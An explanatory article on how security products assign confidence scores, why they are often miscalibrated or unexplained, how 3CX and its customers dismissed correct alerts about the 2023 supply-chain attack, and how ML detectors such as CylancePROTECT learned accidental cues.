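# Unexplained high-confidence scores in security decisions and who answers for them

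## What a security score says and what it leaves out

A security score is a number or grade that a computer program assigns to a file, a network event, a software flaw or a whole company to show how dangerous it is or how likely it is to be part of an attack. Companies rely on these scores because their systems generate far more activity than people could inspect. The score determines what a person looks at next, and in many products it also triggers an action, such as blocking a file or locking an account. Scores often come with little or no explanation. This matters most when someone acts on a score and must later defend the decision to a board of directors, a court or a regulator.

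Scores reach such people through a chain that begins with a detector, a program that examines files or events. When CrowdStrike (2016), a security software vendor, added its machine-learning engine to VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of scanners, the engine returned a confidence score between 60 and 100 for each file it detected, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Customers of CrowdStrike's own product chose the score at which it would block a file. Analysts in a security operations center (SOC), the team that receives a company's alerts, triage the alerts, sorting them into those to close, watch or escalate. An analyst may see that Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a service that looks for compromised accounts, has rated a user "high" risk, the highest of three levels. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security, gets lists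 of software flaws, each with a severity score from 0 to 10. Directors may see one grade for the entire company, which a commercial rating firm has computed from outside, much as a credit agency would.

The board can ask the CISO for more detail, and the CISO can ask the analyst, but the analyst can't pass on details that the detector doesn't provide.

### Probability, rank and severity

The numbers in the chain look alike but mean different things. A probability is a claim about how often an event happens, so it is incomplete until the reader knows which event. CERT/CC, the computer-emergency coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a blank to fill in, "the probability that _____". For the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model, the event is that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, according to the software vendor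 Minimus. Anyone can check such scores by waiting 30 days and counting how many of the flaws were exploited. Microsoft's tiers are harder to check. They express how confident the company is that an unauthorized party knows a user's credentials, so the event is clear, but the word "high" is not tied to a figure.

An anomaly rank expresses how unusual an event is. Elastic's *Troubleshooting machine learning anomaly detection and frequently asked questions* describes the usual method. The software estimates how improbable the observed data are, given past behavior, and maps that estimate to a scale from 0 to 100, with the least probable data at the top. A score of 98 is therefore based on the probability of the data if all is normal. The analyst wants to know the probability of an attack given the data, which is different because a payroll run on the wrong day can be as improbable as a theft.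 Elastic says the method is meant to give the best ranking of the periods in which anomalies occurred. It also says that values near 100 mark the biggest anomalies so far, and that the software rescales old scores as new data arrive. Elastic stores the original score in a separate field, which helps anyone who later has to reconstruct what the analyst saw that day.

A severity grade measures how bad the consequences would be if something happened. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that owns CVSS, states in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, gave the same warning. It also described a rule under which a top score could rest on very little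 information. When a vendor announced a flaw without giving details, the database's analysts assumed the worst and scored it 10.0.

Readers and vendors both mistake percentiles for probabilities. EPSS publishes a percentile beside each probability, and the two differ widely because attackers exploit few flaws. By Minimus's figures, about 88% of flaws have a probability of 10% or lower, and a probability of 25% puts a flaw in the 95th percentile. A flaw at the 90th percentile therefore has a probability between 10% and 25%. Yet a CrowdStrike page on EPSS describes the 90th to 100th percentiles as "extremely likely to be exploited". FIRST's *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* recommends that anyone reporting a single EPSS score give the probability.

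Some products blend these kinds of score. Sophos describes the "Critical" band of its identity risk score as a high-confidence signal, using a word for severity to express certainty. In ReversingLabs software, a file classified as "malicious" with a score of 6 outranks a "suspicious" file with a score of 10, and the company tells users not to read the score on its own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security acknowledges that in its file-analysis system, whoever writes a detection rule assigns it an arbitrary number of points, and the software adds them up.

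### Calibration

If a score really is a probability, we can check its calibration. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about nine in ten of the files it scores 0.9 are malicious. Ranking is a separate ability. Researchers commonly measure it with the ROC-AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. The invented figures below describe a detector's output on 1,000 files.

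| Score | Files with this score | Malicious files among them | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 700 | 0 | 0% |

The ranking is very good, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, but the scores are far too high. A company that blocks everything from 0.90 upward, expecting to be wrong at most one time in ten, blocks 200 files, of which 110 are harmless. Replacing the four scores with 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0 would fix the calibration without changing the order of the files or the ROC-AUC. *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, makes the general point that neural networks can rank almost perfectly and still be systematically overconfident. A vendor who advertises only the ranking has not told the buyer whether a score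 of 0.99 means a 99% chance that the file is harmful.

According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), the confidence scores that SOC analysts see are usually miscalibrated and don't reflect the consequences of a wrong decision. Calibrating the scores helps to a degree. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) applied a probability threshold to the output of Windows malware classifiers and found that calibration let fewer wrong predictions through on two data sets, but also slightly fewer correct ones.

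The correction may fail when attackers change what they send. *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (2026) tested a trained malware detector under altered conditions without changing the detector itself. Accuracy was 0.5767, and the detector's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (0.4902, against 0.5 for chance). Recalibration worsened the results on all four measures in the comparison. Three recalibrated versions still made between 32 and 43 errors per test cell at a confidence of 0.9 or more. The paper presents this as a study of a badly degraded detector, so it shows how a detector can remain highly confident after it stops being accurate, but provides little evidence of how often that happens.

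Language models can also produce confidence scores. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a language model judges security alerts under written instructions to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts with direct support in the evidence. This is a sensible rule for expressing a judgment, but it does not establish how often the verdicts are right. Only a count of the model's past verdicts at 0.8 would show whether four in five were correct.

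### Base rates and the nine-percent alert

The base rate is how common the thing sought is among everything examined. When it is very low, even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's systems generate 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- real alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
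- false alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The analysts receive about 1,099 alerts, of which 99 are real. An alert is right about 9% of the time.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer and shows why it is so low. On the customer's network, the odds that an event is malicious are about 1 to 10,000 before any alert. The detector is 990 times as likely to flag a malicious event as a harmless one (0.99 divided by 0.001), so an alert raises the odds to roughly 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the vendor tested the same detector on a collection that was half malware, the starting odds would be 1 to 1, and an alert would raise them to 990 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns about this difference and recommends that researchers report precision, the share of alerts that are real,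 together with recall, the share of attacks caught. It adds that precision is also misleading if the test data contain too many attacks.

Security researchers have long known this arithmetic. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have 58% real alarms. The share of real alarms depends mainly on the false alarm rate, as it does in the worked example. There, perfect detection would raise the share of real alerts from 9.0% to 9.1%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to about 50%.

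The false-alarm rate improved slowly for two decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put most machine-learning detectors at around one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions near one per thousand, the rate in the worked example. Specialists also still underestimate the effect of the base rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its builders expected, which they later traced to the base rate.

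An alert is still useful when only nine percent of such alerts are real. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) calls a ratio of 1 malicious case to 10,000 common in the field. At that ratio, it points out, a detector with 10% precision does 1,000 times better than picking at random, even though its user sees one success in ten alerts and thinks poorly of it. The same paper suggests that a missed attack may cost millions of times more than a false alarm. In the worked example, an event that raises no alert is also almost certainly harmless, since only one of the 998,901 such events is malicious. For these reasons the builders of the command detector preferred to keep the false positives and have analysts sift them. Axelsson doubted that people would go on sifting. He cited studies of plant control rooms in which operators stopped trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false,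 though he noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

### Material decisions

A nine-percent chance of an intrusion easily justifies an hour of an analyst's time. Whether it justifies a larger response depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed intrusion would do. A decision is material if its consequences are so large that directors, investors or a supervisor may demand an account of it. Securities law has its own test, based on what a reasonable investor would consider important.

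For example, a detector gives a high score to a file on the servers that process card payments, and the CISO has minutes to decide whether to shut them down. Taking the servers offline stops sales, but leaving them on may let a thief continue. If alerts of this kind are right 9% of the time, about ten in eleven shutdowns would be unnecessary, and after any of them the directors will want to know what evidence the company had besides the score.

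A company may also rely on a low score, or on an alert that someone closed, to conclude that no intruder reached customer data and that it need not disclose a breach. Closing an alert tends to leave a less detailed record than escalating it. The instructions in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* state that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert and that a human may never look at it again. If the data turn up for sale months later, the closed alert and its score may be the only record of the company's reasoning.

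### Why the reasons are missing

A model is opaque when its user cannot tell why it gave a particular output. Security scores are opaque for all three reasons that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 article: deliberate secrecy, the user's lack of technical training, and the model's complexity.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason a score goes unexplained. Elastic's *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, a ready-made detection rule, raises an alert whenever Microsoft's service rates a sign-in as high risk. Elastic notes that Microsoft gives no specific details about how it calculates that risk, and then assigns the alert its own risk score of 73. A customer who tries to trace the 73 can get only as far as Microsoft's risk rating. The vendor could end the secrecy by publishing its method, but many directors could not understand it without training or someone to explain it.

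A model's complexity can make its score hard to explain. CrowdStrike wrote in 2016 that its engine extracted millions of numerical values from the files it examined, and that a couple of thousand of them mattered most to the verdict. An engineer with full access can print out those values and still not have a reason that a person would recognize. In a 2026 Help Net Security interview, *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?*, Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX, says that even the builders of today's large models can only approximate why a particular output appeared.

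Asking for reasons is also ambiguous, because it can mean asking for an explanation or a justification. An explanation describes what produced a particular output, while a justification gives reasons and evidence for acting on the output, whatever produced it. If a file scores 0.97, "parts of the file look unusually random" may be a correct explanation, since randomness is among the features CrowdStrike lists. But it justifies little, because harmless programs that compress their own contents also look random. An analyst who finds that the file has been sending passwords to an unknown server has a strong justification for blocking it, but may not know what produced the score. If 97 of the last 100 files with this score on this network proved malicious, that track record also supports blocking the next one, even without an explanation.

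Explanations can also sound right but be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually drove the output. Track records have a different weakness because they depend on someone establishing which files really were malicious. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*, report that analyzing a single program in detail takes an expert hours to weeks, and that skilled experts may still disagree about the label.

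### The accountability argument

Mark Bovens, a political scientist, defined accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. Work on algorithms typically follows him, according to a survey by Maranke Wieringa that *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) summarizes, and speaks of "explanation and/or justification", which leaves open which of the two is owed. With that definition in hand, the worry about unexplained scores becomes an argument with three premises:

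1. A person who is answerable for a decision must be able to give reasons for it.
2. The score on which the person acted supplies no reasons.
3. The vendor, who could supply them, does not answer for the decision.
4. So nobody can give the reasons.

The conclusion describes an accountability gap, in which someone is answerable but the reasons are unavailable. This differs from the "responsibility gap" in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), where it is hard to say who is responsible. A CISO who shuts down the payment system knows that they will have to answer to the board.

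The argument is not quite valid without the further assumption that the answerable person had only the score to go on. Premise 1 is a norm, and it makes the missing reasons a failure rather than an inconvenience. Premise 2 holds for a bare confidence score but less well for CVSS, whose scores come with a string of letters recording the values used to calculate them. Testimony from both sides of the sale supports premise 3. Debes says that "I trusted the vendor" has never been a great defense, and that buying a consequential system one cannot explain even at a high level is a governance failure, though he cites no ruling. Raff and colleagues, several of whom work for CrowdStrike, write that the human professionals who use generative AI tools will ultimately be responsible for the results. The premise also assumes that the vendor has reasons to give, which is doubtful when a system is opaque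 because it is complex.

Each proposed remedy is meant to make one of these steps false. Three target premise 2: models simple enough to read, software that explains a score after the fact, and language models that write out a reasoning chain (steps from evidence to conclusion that a reader can check one by one). Having analysts collect their own evidence before anyone acts targets the unstated assumption. Contracts and laws that require the vendor to give reasons or share the liability target premise 3.

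Premise 1 also has critics, who would accept something other than reasons, such as a measured track record or effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to have a model changed. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right to test. An algorithm can't be cross-examined as a human decision-maker can, but it can be run again on the same case with one fact changed. If it returned 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, the person affected, or a licensed representative, could find out which changes would have raised the score above the threshold without seeing the inside of the model.

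## The 3CX alerts of 2023 and a correct warning taken for a false alarm

In March 2023, security products at many companies began to block a desktop phone program made by 3CX, a supplier of business telephone software. The alerts were correct, because attackers had put malicious code into the program before 3CX shipped it. This was a supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. For about a week, 3CX and many of its customers took the alerts for false alarms.

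3CX claimed more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Mandiant, the incident-response firm 3CX hired, later found that the attackers had got into 3CX through an earlier supply chain attack. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that a 3CX employee had downloaded infected software in 2022 from the website of Trading Technologies, a maker of trading software. Mandiant had never found concrete evidence of one software supply chain attack leading to another until then. The attackers, whom several security firms linked to North Korea, then stole credentials from defense and cryptocurrency companies, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalog of attack campaigns.

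### From the first alerts to the disclosure

Some products reacted early. Palo Alto Networks' *3CXDesktopApp Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company's software blocked malicious code in the phone program at 127 customers between March 9 and March 30. BlackBerry (2023) writes that by mid-March several users had reported alerts, which most of them believed were false.

On Wednesday, March 22, SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX program. The company sells endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches the programs running on each computer and can stop them. Its software quarantined the 3CX installers by default. Customers started asking on 3CX's support forum whether the detections were false positives, according to ReversingLabs' *Red flags flew over software supply chain-compromised 3CX update*. Fortinet reports that many organizations decided they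 were and set their security products to ignore the program.

3CX also treated the alert as a false alarm. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that he had seen an alert the week before, but security products often flagged internet phone programs, so "we didn't take it that seriously". His staff uploaded the program to the VirusTotal website, where none of the scanners flagged it, "so we just left it at that". Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) summarizes an email from Galea to The Register, which says they repeated the check a few days later and got the same result. Proteus Cyber's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* reports that 3CX's support staff on the forum called the alert a potential false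 positive.

According to *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (Thick, 2023), SentinelOne's software first flagged the program at one Australian IT provider on Sunday night, March 26, and in many cases removed it. The program still spread among the provider's phone customers from late Tuesday afternoon until midday on Thursday.

On Wednesday, March 29, CrowdStrike announced that attackers were using the 3CX program, and other firms published their own analyses the same day. The infected installers stayed on 3CX's website until that evening, according to Tenable. On Thursday morning Galea confirmed the malware in a forum post that ReversingLabs quotes, and wrote that "it was reported to us yesterday night". That may be true of CrowdStrike's findings, but it leaves out an earlier alert. Galea told CyberScoop the same Thursday that he had seen that alert a week earlier.

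The warnings therefore went unheeded for 20 days after the first block that Palo Alto Networks counted, and for seven days after customers began to ask about them. The seven-day figure is the fairer measure of 3CX's delay, since customers were asking the company directly by March 22.

### What the alert contained

SentinelOne's detection was labeled "penetration framework or shellcode", according to Proteus Cyber. Shellcode is a small piece of machine code that attackers get a running program to execute, often without saving it as a separate file. A penetration framework is a toolkit for breaking into computers that both hired testers and criminals use. An administrator could tell from the label and the quarantine which program the product had stopped and the general kind of behavior it had found. The label did not show where in the program the code came from, what the code would do next,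 or how this differed from the behavior that had set off so many false alarms about phone software.

Analysts worked out the rest after the disclosure. Huntress (2023), a security firm that serves small and mid-size businesses, traced the attack through these steps:

1. The phone program loaded an altered copy of ffmpeg, a common media library.
2. The altered library opened a second file, a Microsoft graphics library, and found encrypted data that the attackers had attached to it.
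3. It decrypted the data and ran the resulting code in memory.
4. That code waited seven days, then fetched an icon file from the code-hosting site GitHub.
5. Encrypted text at the end of the icon file contained the address of a server that the attackers controlled.

The last stage was a program that stole system information and passwords saved in web browsers.

The vendors may not have been able to give this account when the alerts first appeared. In Palo Alto Networks' blog post *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a customer complains, "You demolished my call center", after the company's software blocked the phone program. According to the post, the company's researchers then needed almost a day to work out what their own AI had detected. The post uses this story to promote the software's foresight, so it is not a neutral source, but the delay is plausible because blocking an attack early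 also destroys evidence. Palo Alto Networks acknowledged in 2023 that it could not obtain the next part of the malware or determine what it did, because its software had stopped the shellcode.

### Why ignoring the alert looked reasonable

Unblocking the program was the wrong decision, but it was easier to defend than keeping the block. The program came from a known supplier through its normal update system and had a valid digital signature. Similar alerts had been wrong before, VirusTotal showed nothing, and the supplier's staff thought this alert was false. An administrator who kept the block had only one line of text to justify a day without phone calls.

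Together, these reassurances were much weaker than they looked. Most of them depended on 3CX being uncompromised, so an administrator could learn almost nothing from them about whether it had been compromised. A digital signature shows who issued a file and is supposed to show that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the file is harmless. ReversingLabs found that two versions of the altered media library carried 3CX's own certificate, probably because the company's build system signed whatever components it was given. The attackers had also added their data to the Microsoft library in a way that left Microsoft's signature apparently intact, so Windows reported no problem. Apple had checked the Mac version for malware and approved it. If attackers control a supplier's build system, the signature and the update channel look the same as for a clean release, and support staff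 who know nothing of the attack will honestly tell customers that all is well.

VirusTotal was independent of 3CX, but its scanners mainly examine the file itself, where the malicious code was encrypted. SentinelOne's software had instead reacted to what the program did while running. The second check added a little to the first, since vendors update their scanners daily, but it had the same limitation.

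The history of false alarms was a better reason for doubt, because few alerts are real when attacks are rare. In the week of the disclosure, Microsoft's Defender wrongly flagged many links to the video-meeting service Zoom. A comment in Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* suggests that so many false alerts may lead security teams to ignore valid warnings.

After repeated false alarms, administrators also learn to write exclusions, which are standing instructions for a security product to ignore a particular program. In *ROP exploit prevented*, an undated post on a Sophos forum, Steven asks for help with a different internet phone program that Sophos keeps blocking. His company has used it for years, he is sure the flag is false, and he has already added four exclusions. In *Screenconnect installer flagged by SentinelOne*, customers of the remote-support product ScreenConnect describe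 making similar exclusions.

The risk an exclusion adds depends on its scope. The narrowest kind covers one exact file and stops working when the supplier updates that file, so administrators have a reason to exclude a whole folder or everything that carries the supplier's signature. An exclusion for everything with 3CX's signature would have covered the altered media library too. Fortinet describes the exclusions that customers set that week as "poorly scoped", and Elastic told its customers not to create any for these alerts. Palo Alto Networks writes that organizations that overrode its block "learned painful lessons", but doesn't say how many did so or what they lost.

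### Facts that would have changed the decision

A fact about a program should change an administrator's mind if it is much more common among compromised programs than among harmless ones. Suppose that one in 100 alerts about phone software is real. A fact that is ten times as common among compromised programs raises the chance that an alert is real from 1% to about 9%. A fact that is 500 times as common raises it to about 83%.

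The behavior that triggered the first alerts was probably closer to the weaker kind of evidence. According to Palo Alto Networks, thousands of legitimate applications load code into memory the way the 3CX program did. The attackers' later actions were far harder to explain innocently. CrowdStrike (2023) reported that infected computers were contacting the attackers' servers and receiving further malware, and that in a few cases a person was operating the computer remotely. Such evidence is almost conclusive, but it appears only after the attack has succeeded.

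The changes to the program's files were detectable from the start. ReversingLabs compared the last clean Windows version with the first infected one and found that somebody had modified the Microsoft library after Microsoft signed it, which doesn't normally happen when a company builds software and can't happen by accident. The media library also now referred to the modified file, and its compilation date differed from that of most of the program's other libraries, although files in such programs usually share a date. Few administrators could have done this work, since ReversingLabs sells software that makes these comparisons and already knew that the program was infected. But 3CX had both versions and its build records, so an alert about an altered Microsoft file in the new version would have given the company something specific to check.

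Network records were easier to search. The attackers' servers had names that imitated Microsoft services such as Edge and Azure, and a phone program has no obvious reason to contact a fake Microsoft address. VMware later found connections to these servers from as early as March 6. But because of the seven-day wait, an administrator who looked on the day of the installation would have found nothing. There would also have been no connections to find if a security product had stopped the code before it contacted the servers.

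The easiest evidence to check was on 3CX's own forum. Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023) reproduces a post in which vx-underground, a group that collects malware, says that customers had reported flags from CrowdStrike, ESET, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne products before the public disclosure. The four products may be prone to the same errors on phone software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent detections would be. Still, a wave of alerts from different vendors was unlike the occasional flag Galea was used to, and an administrator could notice the difference without technical skill.

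3CX changed its mind when it received reasons. Galea told The Register that the company could grasp the extent of the breach only after CrowdStrike "gave us full details", as Vumetric reports. Because CrowdStrike reached the same verdict as the earlier alerts, this is the closest the case comes to testing what reasons add. It is a poor test, since the details came with wide publicity and confirmation from other firms, and Galea had an interest in presenting the earlier warnings as inadequate. CrowdStrike also explains that "high confidence" in its reports means a judgment is based on high-quality information from multiple sources, which a reader can ask to see. It says that such judgments are not certain and may still be wrong.

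### Whether better procedures would have been enough

One can also argue that the alert already contained enough information and that people handled it badly. SentinelOne's software had quarantined the installers, so customers were protected as long as they left the block in place while they asked about it. They did not need to know why the software had flagged the installers. Many could have waited with little disruption, because 3CX offered a web-based version that required no installation and, by 3CX's own estimate, did 95% of what the desktop version did.

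This argument is persuasive for customers who could switch to the web version. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because a company that leaves every block in place also loses the use of harmless programs after false alarms, and most programs don't have such a convenient substitute. Palo Alto Networks concludes that organizations that trusted its AI avoided a disaster, but judging a policy of always trusting it would also require knowing how often it had blocked harmless software. Even when the evidence is good, acting on it can be disruptive. After the disclosure, Huntress sent its partners 2,783 incident reports about infected copies of the program, but it chose not to disconnect the affected computers automatically because doing so might have cut off their phone systems.

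3CX's reply was a more serious failure. The company told customers that the alert was probably false, although it could only say that it had found nothing so far. Customers could reasonably assume that 3CX had investigated its own program, when it had mainly consulted a public website. The security vendors could also have done more. Each customer saw only its own alerts, while SentinelOne could see the spike across its customers from March 22. Palo Alto Networks says it understood what it had detected days before CrowdStrike's announcement, but its blog post mentions no warning to 3CX.

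Poor procedure therefore explains most of the customers' mistake, since the block would have protected them even without an explanation. The missing explanation matters more for 3CX. The company had seen many similar flags, and it could not tell from the label whether to treat this one differently or which file to examine.

3CX's forum now has a section called *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff promise to take each alert to the company whose product raised it and report back. This makes staff responsible for finding out the reasons, though they may not succeed. In an undated forum thread, *False positive EDR System Alert*, 3CX's staff ask a customer which version is installed and what ESET has said about the alert. When no answer arrives, they mark the alert as a "false positive", noting that they have had no similar reports, and advise the customer to keep asking ESET why its software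 flags the program.

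## Detectors that scored well for the wrong reasons

The products that flagged the 3CX program were right, although few people believed them. But a detector can also be right in testing for reasons unrelated to attacks, and then fail when conditions change. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model picks up an accidental cue that separates attacks from harmless activity in the data used to build it, but not elsewhere. The scores don't reveal the problem, because they are confident and correct on the test data.

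### The Cylance antivirus product

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney firm Skylight Cyber disclosed a weakness in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to score files. They reported that adding content that doesn't affect what a file does could change its score from confidently malicious to confidently benign. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

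Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, confirmed the problem within three days but disputed its extent, writing that it affected only one component of the product in certain circumstances (BlackBerry, 2019). The bypass worked in half of the company's internal tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The company made the product better at detecting manipulation and removed the features (measurable file properties that a model uses) that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs, a testing firm, to check the repair. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product blocked every altered sample.

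The CERT Coordination Center was less optimistic. It called over-reliance on specific details a common weakness of machine learning, expected no easy solution, and advised companies to also use other kinds of detection. A customer who saw only the score could not have told an altered file from a harmless one. The correct scores were misleading too, because they made the product seem to have recognized something essential about malware.

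### Training a tree to imitate a detector

Ashkenazy and Zini found the weakness by analyzing one product closely. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, published Trustee, a program that looks for accidental cues in a more general way. It trains a decision tree, called a surrogate, to imitate an opaque model. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and each path through them ends in an answer such as "attack" or "harmless". The opaque model still makes the decisions, while people study the tree to learn how the model might be making them.

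Trustee needs a set of data, preferably the data that trained the model, and a way to get the model's answers. It then works as follows:

1. It runs all the data through the opaque model and records the answers. These replace the true labels, because the tree has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well.
2. It draws a random sample, typically 30% of the data, and divides it into a training part and a test part.
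3. It trains a tree on the training part and tries it on the test part.
4. It finds the examples on which the tree and the model disagreed, and adds them to the data again with the model's answers, so that later trees are more likely to get them right.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, typically 50 times, and keeps the tree that best matches the model.
6. It prunes this tree to its main branches.
7. It repeats the entire process, typically ten times, and picks the pruned tree that agrees most with the others.

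The last step guards against a tree shaped by an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped this step and ran Trustee 50 times on the same detector, a few of the trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

Fidelity measures how closely the tree's answers match the model's. For detectors, Trustee uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

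These measures normally compare a detector with the truth, but here they compare the tree with the detector. Precision is the share of the tree's "attack" answers that the detector also gave, and recall is the share of the detector's "attack" answers that the tree also gave. A fidelity of 1 means that the tree and the detector gave the same answer every time, including any time the detector was wrong.

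A tree with high fidelity may be too large to read. For one detector, Trustee produced a tree with 899 nodes, each either a test or a final answer. Pruning shrinks the tree by keeping only the branches that handle the most examples. The user chooses how many to keep, usually about ten. The pruned tree loses some fidelity, but a person can check its rules against what they know about attacks.

### A worked example

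Suppose an opaque detector scans 1,000 files and flags 500 as malicious. The invented decision tree below imitates it by checking whether a file was built after 2020 and, if not, whether it reads saved passwords.

| Path through the tree | Tree's answer | Files | Files on which the detector agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built after 2020 | Malicious | 480 | 478 |
| Built earlier, reads saved passwords | Malicious | 15 | 14 |
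| Built earlier, does not read them | Harmless | 505 | 497 |

The tree classifies 495 files as malicious, and the detector classifies 492 of those as malicious too. Precision is therefore 492/495, or 99.4%, and recall is 492/500, or 98.4%. Fidelity is 0.989.

The question about passwords makes sense, but it decides only 15 malicious cases. The build date decides almost everything, and even a reader without technical training can see that this is absurd, because companies release harmless software every day. The reader can then ask where the files came from. Perhaps the developers took their malware from a recent collection and their harmless files from old office computers. If so, the detector would do very well on any test that used the same two sources, but on a customer's network it would probably block new software updates and let old malware through.

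### Accidental cues in published detectors

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models whose results they could reproduce. One was a neural network that distinguished traffic in a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between networks, from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced its decisions perfectly with three questions, each about a single byte of the recorded data, and none of those bytes related to VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic contained an extra block of address information that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked. This shifted the bytes that followed, so the byte tested by the first question held a protocol code in one group and part of a computer's hardware address in the other, which was enough to tell the two kinds of recording apart.

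Another detector, nPrintML, looked for attacks using 4,480 features, each a single bit from the technical information at the start of a packet, and had an F1 score of 0.999. The tree relied on a counter called time to live, which limits how many routers a packet can pass through. In the training data, the attacks came from outside the test network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter showed where a packet came from. Jacobs and colleagues removed this counter and other prominent features, retraining the model each time. With only the bits for optional connection settings left, the F1 score was still 0.990 because the data contained so many other accidental cues.

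They then tried the original detector on about 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. It recognized none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows (attempts to overwhelm a service) and about 14% of 1,366 port scans (probes for open services on a computer). Its average F1 score fell to 0.282. The labels for this test came from the alerts of Suricata, another intrusion detector, so some may be wrong, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop. The detector seems to have caught even those port scans only because they lacked a second packet. Most scans in its training data consisted of one packet, and it apparently treated the absence of a second as the sign of a scan, but most scans on the campus network had a second packet.

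Given these results, a detector's track record can justify acting on an unexplained score only if the record comes from conditions like the company's own. A score of 0.999 on data containing the accidental cues the detector relies on is almost no evidence that its next alert on a different network will be correct.

### Matching answers without matching the mechanism

A surrogate tree can itself be misleading. The VPN tree had a fidelity of 1.00 but did not describe how the detector worked. Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes the tree used in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. If the detector had worked like the tree, it would have misclassified all of these samples, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955.

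The detector seems to have had several interchangeable cues, and the tree needed only three of them. When the researchers randomly altered the first 128 bytes, the F1 score fell to 0.398, which they compared to flipping a coin. This supports their conclusion that the detector depended on accidental cues near the start of each recording, but it does not prove it, since a model may also do badly on scrambled data that look unlike anything in its training. The researchers themselves advise keeping altered data realistic.

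A surrogate tree can also make a detector look more sensible than it is. Heartbleed is a flaw that lets an attacker trick a server into sending back data from its memory. A detector trained on a popular collection of recorded attacks identified every Heartbleed attack in its test data, and the first split in its surrogate tree checked whether the server had sent an unusually large reply. This check is reasonable because the leaked data make the reply larger. But when the researchers removed that feature and repeated the analysis, they found a second cue, which was the long total time between the server's packets. That time was long because the attacker in the recordings had kept the connection open between messages.

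The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection after the server replied. The detector missed all 1,000. The server's replies were about as large as before, so the decision tree's first split, which tests reply size, would presumably have caught these attacks. An expert who had judged the detector by its tree alone might have approved it.

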